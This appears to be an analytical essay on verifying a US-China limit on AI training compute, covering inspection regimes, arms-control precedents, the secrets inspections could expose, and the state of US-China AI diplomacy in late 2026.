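The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state request a surprise inspection if it suspects another of breaking the rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar right to request inspections of facilities suspected of exceeding a compute threshold. This would let inspectors follow the evidence, including to undeclared sites, without using up visits on sites that nobody suspects.

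But a challenge inspection requires an accusation, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have not used formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a great power as its patron. In an agreement between the United States and China, each suspect would itself be a great power. A request could also expose the source of the suspicion. The Joint Chiefs foresaw this in 1963 and insisted that the United States be able to demand an inspection based on secret intelligence, without first proving from public seismic data where the tremor had occurred. The four reserved visits would work similarly, since the agreement would already provide for them and a state could use one without formally accusing anyone.

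### Continuous verification

The most demanding alternative is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips. The parties could need fewer inspections if engineers later developed tamper-resistant monitoring for the chips.

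The draft also bans concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. This would make claim 5 much easier to test once inspectors had found a suspicious site, because they would only need to show that it exceeded the limit, not reconstruct what the chips had been doing. Finding such a small group of chips would still be hard, since satellites can miss sites with thousands.

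Permanent teams the size of Votkinsk's at all 60 declared sites would require 1,800 people. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would impose costs on industry, risk leaking sensitive information, and give up some beneficial uses of AI. They accept these drawbacks because they believe superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, but a government that wanted only to slow a rival down might not accept them.

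### Monitoring first, visits second

Andersson Sundén and two colleagues looked for a middle way in the history of arms control. At a two-day research event in April 2026, they used data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties used their own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organization 47 percent of the time. These organizations were also eight to nine times as likely as states to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that operate between visits.

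The authors propose a new international organization with three layers of verification:

- Continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, along with data that companies volunteer.
- On-site inspections in response to anomalies or requests from member states, plus routine visits to the most important facilities.
- Challenge inspections that unusual computing activity triggers automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

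The data support this design less strongly than the paper suggests. They show which mechanisms negotiators chose, but not whether those mechanisms caught or deterred violations. The record of two-party agreements also favors something closer to New START, in which each state inspects the other, than to a new organization. But the proposal addresses two weaknesses of a small quota, because monitoring would continue between visits and inspectors could go where something looked wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency already works on a much larger scale, carrying out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. At that rate, 60 data centers would receive about 138 verification activities a year.

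Hiring would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The organization would also have to revise its procedures continually as AI changed.

Automatic triggers would need a very low rate of false alarms. If power meters wrongly flagged one honest site in a thousand each day, roughly the rate in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, 40 honest inference-only sites would produce about 15 false alarms a year. If inspectors answered every alarm with a visit, they would have about three of their 18 visits left for everything else. The parties would need to check most alarms another way first, such as by requesting that day's records.

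## Would states accept this mix, and would it hold?

Inspectors who come more often and stay longer catch more violations, but they also see more of what the host wants to keep secret. Both governments would have to accept that exposure when they signed an agreement and for years afterward. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 percent of all arms control agreements have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, but such verification has declined since. Even under New START, inspections stopped years before the treaty expired, and Russia refused to resume them.

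### Why inspections are hard to agree on

Building weapons is expensive, and two rivals could often save money by agreeing on limits. The usual explanation for why they rarely do is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, because an honest state could prove its honesty by letting the other side look. They offer a different explanation:

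1. A state will keep to a limit only if the other side is likely enough to catch it cheating.
2. If the other side's satellites and spies are good enough for this, the agreement needs no inspections.
3. If they are not, the state has to give inspectors access.
4. Access that reveals compliance also reveals weaknesses, which the other side could exploit in a war or an arms race.
5. If the other side would gain more by exploiting those weaknesses than by keeping the agreement, the access is too dangerous to grant.
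6. When no level of access is both informative enough and safe enough, no agreement is possible.

Their model expresses the first step as a formula. Without the discount they apply to future gains, a state will keep to the limit if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

- λ is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds within a given period.
- τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not succeeded.
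- S is the value of the agreement, which spares both sides the cost of an arms race or a war.
- G is the gain from successful cheating, compared with being caught.
- k is the cost of the attempt.

The required chance of detection can rise quickly. Suppose, using invented values, that λ is 10 percent, S is 5, G is 20 and k is 0.2. The chance of detection then has to be at least 29 percent. If the gain from cheating doubles to 40, it has to be at least 73 percent. If the gain stays at 20 but cheating is twice as likely to succeed, it has to be at least 70 percent. Making 18 random visits to 60 declared sites would have about a 30 percent chance of uncovering a single violator, and only if every site kept good records.

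The model also assumes that everyone learns at once when cheating succeeds, so the cheater loses the benefits of the agreement. If a state could hide a secretly trained AI system, it could keep those benefits, and the chance of detection would have to be higher still.

Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them as a check on Germany. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

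Other scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy because the trade-off usually rules out inspections intrusive enough to reassure them. The two explanations are difficult to separate. Daley points out that negotiators failed to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention partly because of disputes over business secrets and export controls, both of which would come up again in talks about data centers.

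### What a visit to a data center could give away

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worse when a limited activity closely resembles a permitted one, because inspectors then need more access. It is milder when the sites belong to civilian companies and contain few other secrets.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. Daley draws on it to compare missiles with biotechnology. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centers are easy to see, like silos, but they have mixed uses, like fermenters, because the same chips may serve permitted research, commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

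The model itself may be the most valuable secret at an inspected site. An inspector who copied its parameters would have the whole model, while a New START inspector who saw too much of a warhead would have learned only something about its design. Customer records could also show which companies and government agencies depend on the model, and for what.

Even the facts that inspectors came to check could be sensitive. Daley notes that inspectors might learn how quickly a state could mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites are used for national security work. China may have particular reason to worry, because outsiders can estimate its data center capacity only roughly, and inspections would replace much of that uncertainty with chip counts. The United States could then use the counts to see how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them.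 Britain similarly feared between the wars that inspectors would discover how weak it was.

Under an equal quota of visits, the United States would probably give away less than a more secretive state would, because much about its data centers is already public through permits, company filings and a free press.

### Better analysis helps both inspectors and spies

Sensors and software can replace some visits, but Daley objects that the same tools also help a state learn things the agreement was never meant to reveal. Even if a data center sent the other side only a short daily report confirming that its training stayed within the limit, a long series of these reports might show how often the company runs experiments, and gaps might show how reliable its chips are. An AI system could combine the reports with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and published research to estimate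 when the next model would be ready. The host would also have to consider what future systems might learn from data it hands over today.

Daley describes this as a feedback loop. Fear of spying leads the host to release less data, which leaves the other side less certain that the host is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use this uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. In the test-ban debates, for example, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so opponents could choose the ones that made cheating look easiest. The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three visits or seven was also about how much doubt to accept.

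Supporters of AI verification reply that inspectors can check a claim without seeing the secrets behind it. Managed access allows this during a visit, and the network taps and isolated machines that Cankaya proposes would allow it for records. A later version might use zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could in principle prove that a run used less than 10^27 FLOP without disclosing the model's size or its training data. Cankaya treats these proofs as a fallback in case they mature enough to become the better choice.

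Coe and Vaynman's model supports this approach. In the model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether states were complying, however tempting it was to cheat. A narrow proof can help without being perfect, as long as it improves detection faster than it exposes weaknesses.

Daley shares the goal but considers it unproven that it can be met against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, which is far from testing a whole system. The host would also need a way to check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. No rule about inspectors' data can stop a government from combining that data with what its own spies learn.

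### Would discovery come in time?

Under New START, the United States could tolerate discovering a violation late. The American and Russian arsenals were roughly equal, and a few hidden warheads would not have changed that or kept American forces from responding to an attack.

A single training run might matter more. It could be over within months, and the owner could copy the finished model at once. If inspectors discover the run only after that, Daley says, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Daley therefore wants chips to report their use during training, and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity. The parties would also agree in advance on penalties, which could begin with extra inspections and extend to losing access to the other side's market.

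The harm from discovering a violation late depends on how long an advantage in AI lasts. If a state could use a more capable model to speed up its research, a lead of a few months might keep growing until its rival could never catch up. The rival would then gain little from discovering the violation. The leading state would also have little reason to accept monitoring, because early warning would help its rival respond.

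Some writers give reasons to doubt that such a lead would last. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that rivals can extract much of the value of an American model by studying the answers of publicly released versions, a technique called distillation. This makes a commercial lead harder to keep. Distillation would help rivals much less against a secret model, because they could not ask it questions.

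A lead in AI might also not give a country a decisive military advantage. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy discussed AI's effect on nuclear deterrence in an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. If both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons despite the other's AI, neither could safely use a lead in AI to attack or coerce the other. The country that was behind could still suffer economically, but it would have time to respond.

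Nobody knows which view is right, and governments may act on their own guesses. An agreement should be easiest to reach when both governments expect any lead to be short. For that situation, Daley suggests requiring states to declare large runs but not limiting the size of those runs. Each state would still get some warning of the other's work, and neither would have to stop development. A state would also gain less by hiding a run, because it could legally do the same run openly.

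### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

People who warn about AI often compare it to nuclear weapons, and several nuclear specialists objected to the comparison in 2026. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison is misdirecting AI policy. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) discuss what eighty years of nuclear governance can and cannot teach about AI, a very different technology. They argue that countries should govern AI at home, which is harder and more urgent, before they aim for international frameworks.

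Ankit Panda nevertheless thinks the comparison is useful in some areas, including verification. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) praise the technical work on AI verification but warn that efforts to turn it into diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions may fail. In nuclear arms control, the main obstacles to strong verification were political.

They also think AI researchers often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear program stays civilian, and tries to detect quickly if anyone diverts enough material for a weapon. Arms control treaties let governments check each other's compliance with limits they have both accepted. A limit on training runs would need elements of both. The American government would have to supervise its own AI companies, and China would have to be able to check that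 it was doing so.

Panda and McKeon advise governments to avoid worst-case thinking. When a technology could do enormous harm, officials find it hard to ignore even unlikely dangers. The fear of a surprise Soviet attack, for example, shaped American planning for decades. Good verification can reduce uncertainty about such dangers. But if a government insists on ruling out every imaginable violation, no system will satisfy it, and it will lose the chance to rule out the more likely ones.

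They also call definitions and mechanics annoying but critical, and the question of how to count reinforcement learning towards the ceiling is a good example. Finally, they recommend starting the technical work before an agreement looks likely. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested methods for monitoring nuclear tests long before negotiators wrote them into a treaty. The group took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

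Critics rightly argue that a limit on training compute may not stay useful for long. A warhead was about as destructive in 2026 as when New START entered into force in 2011, so a limit of 1,550 warheads still restricted destructive power by about the same amount. A limit of 10^27 FLOP could become much less useful within a few years. Daley notes that better algorithms could let a legal training run produce the capabilities that the limit was meant to prevent, and that models can also improve by using more computation on each answer. The parties would have to renegotiate the number repeatedly, and each negotiation would give a dissatisfied government a chance to leave. For these reasons, the nuclear record is a better guide to how to design inspections than to whether the two countries will want them.

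### Where Washington and Beijing stood in late 2026

The United States and China were talking about AI, but not about a system of this kind. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a separate dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House called the November talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

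Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that President Donald Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

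Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would also be very hard to verify, since inspectors would have to examine how armies make decisions. In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

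BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but the Chinese account does not mention one. BigGo Finance also says the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. As far as is publicly known, the two countries did not agree to limit training runs or to let inspectors into data centers.

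Other statements that week made such an agreement look less likely. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reports that Trump promised in a speech at the same gathering to block any "globalist regulation" of AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in chips and that American companies needed to keep their lead. A government that expects its lead to last has less reason to accept a limit on both sides.

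The Chinese government objected to Amodei's September essay on slowing AI, which proposed eventual coordination with authoritarian governments but also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and to restrict Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

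Amodei was writing as a company executive, not for the American government, and these reactions do not show that China would reject every form of verification. Chinese and Western researchers cooperated on the November paper by Shih and colleagues, which considers verification through oversight, technical proofs and computing infrastructure. Shih and colleagues call for more joint testing and more contact with government and industry. But Xiang's objection is serious for any agreement with inspections. If Chinese officials expect the United States to use what inspectors learn to tighten export controls, they have a reason to refuse access even if they intend to comply.

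### Private owners and third countries

New START's inspectors visited military bases, which each government could order open. Companies own most large AI data centers, and a single visit can affect several of them. At Colossus in Memphis, inspectors would enter a building owned by one of Elon Musk's companies to examine chips that Anthropic rents, some of which may be running work for Anthropic's customers. These companies have different secrets and might want different protections. Under Daley's proposal, national law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records.

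Private ownership can make inspections easier to accept. In Coe and Vaynman's analysis, a civilian company's site is less sensitive than a weapons factory because inspectors are less likely to find military secrets there. This advantage disappears if the company also works for the armed forces. But companies could delay or oppose an agreement that both governments wanted, especially if inspections interrupted service or exposed trade secrets to foreign competitors.

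Data centers in third countries create a separate problem. Suppose a Chinese company rents 40,000 H100s from an American cloud provider in a Gulf state. That is enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year, but the site might appear on neither country's list because it is outside Chinese and American territory. The parties could require each state to report runs by its own companies anywhere in the world. They would still need the host country's permission to visit, and the cloud provider's records to find out who rented the chips.

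A host country would have reasons to hesitate. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that data centers may increasingly attract the attention of adversaries who want to harm their rivals. A detailed declaration or an inspector's notes could help such an adversary choose a target, and the host would take on this risk for an agreement between two other countries.

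The United States is already trying to control some of this computing by other means. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers could rent in overseas data centers. To enforce such rules, American officials need to know who is renting which chips. Inspectors checking for hidden training runs would need the same information, so a Chinese company that reported its foreign rentals under an agreement could help the United States cut off those rentals.
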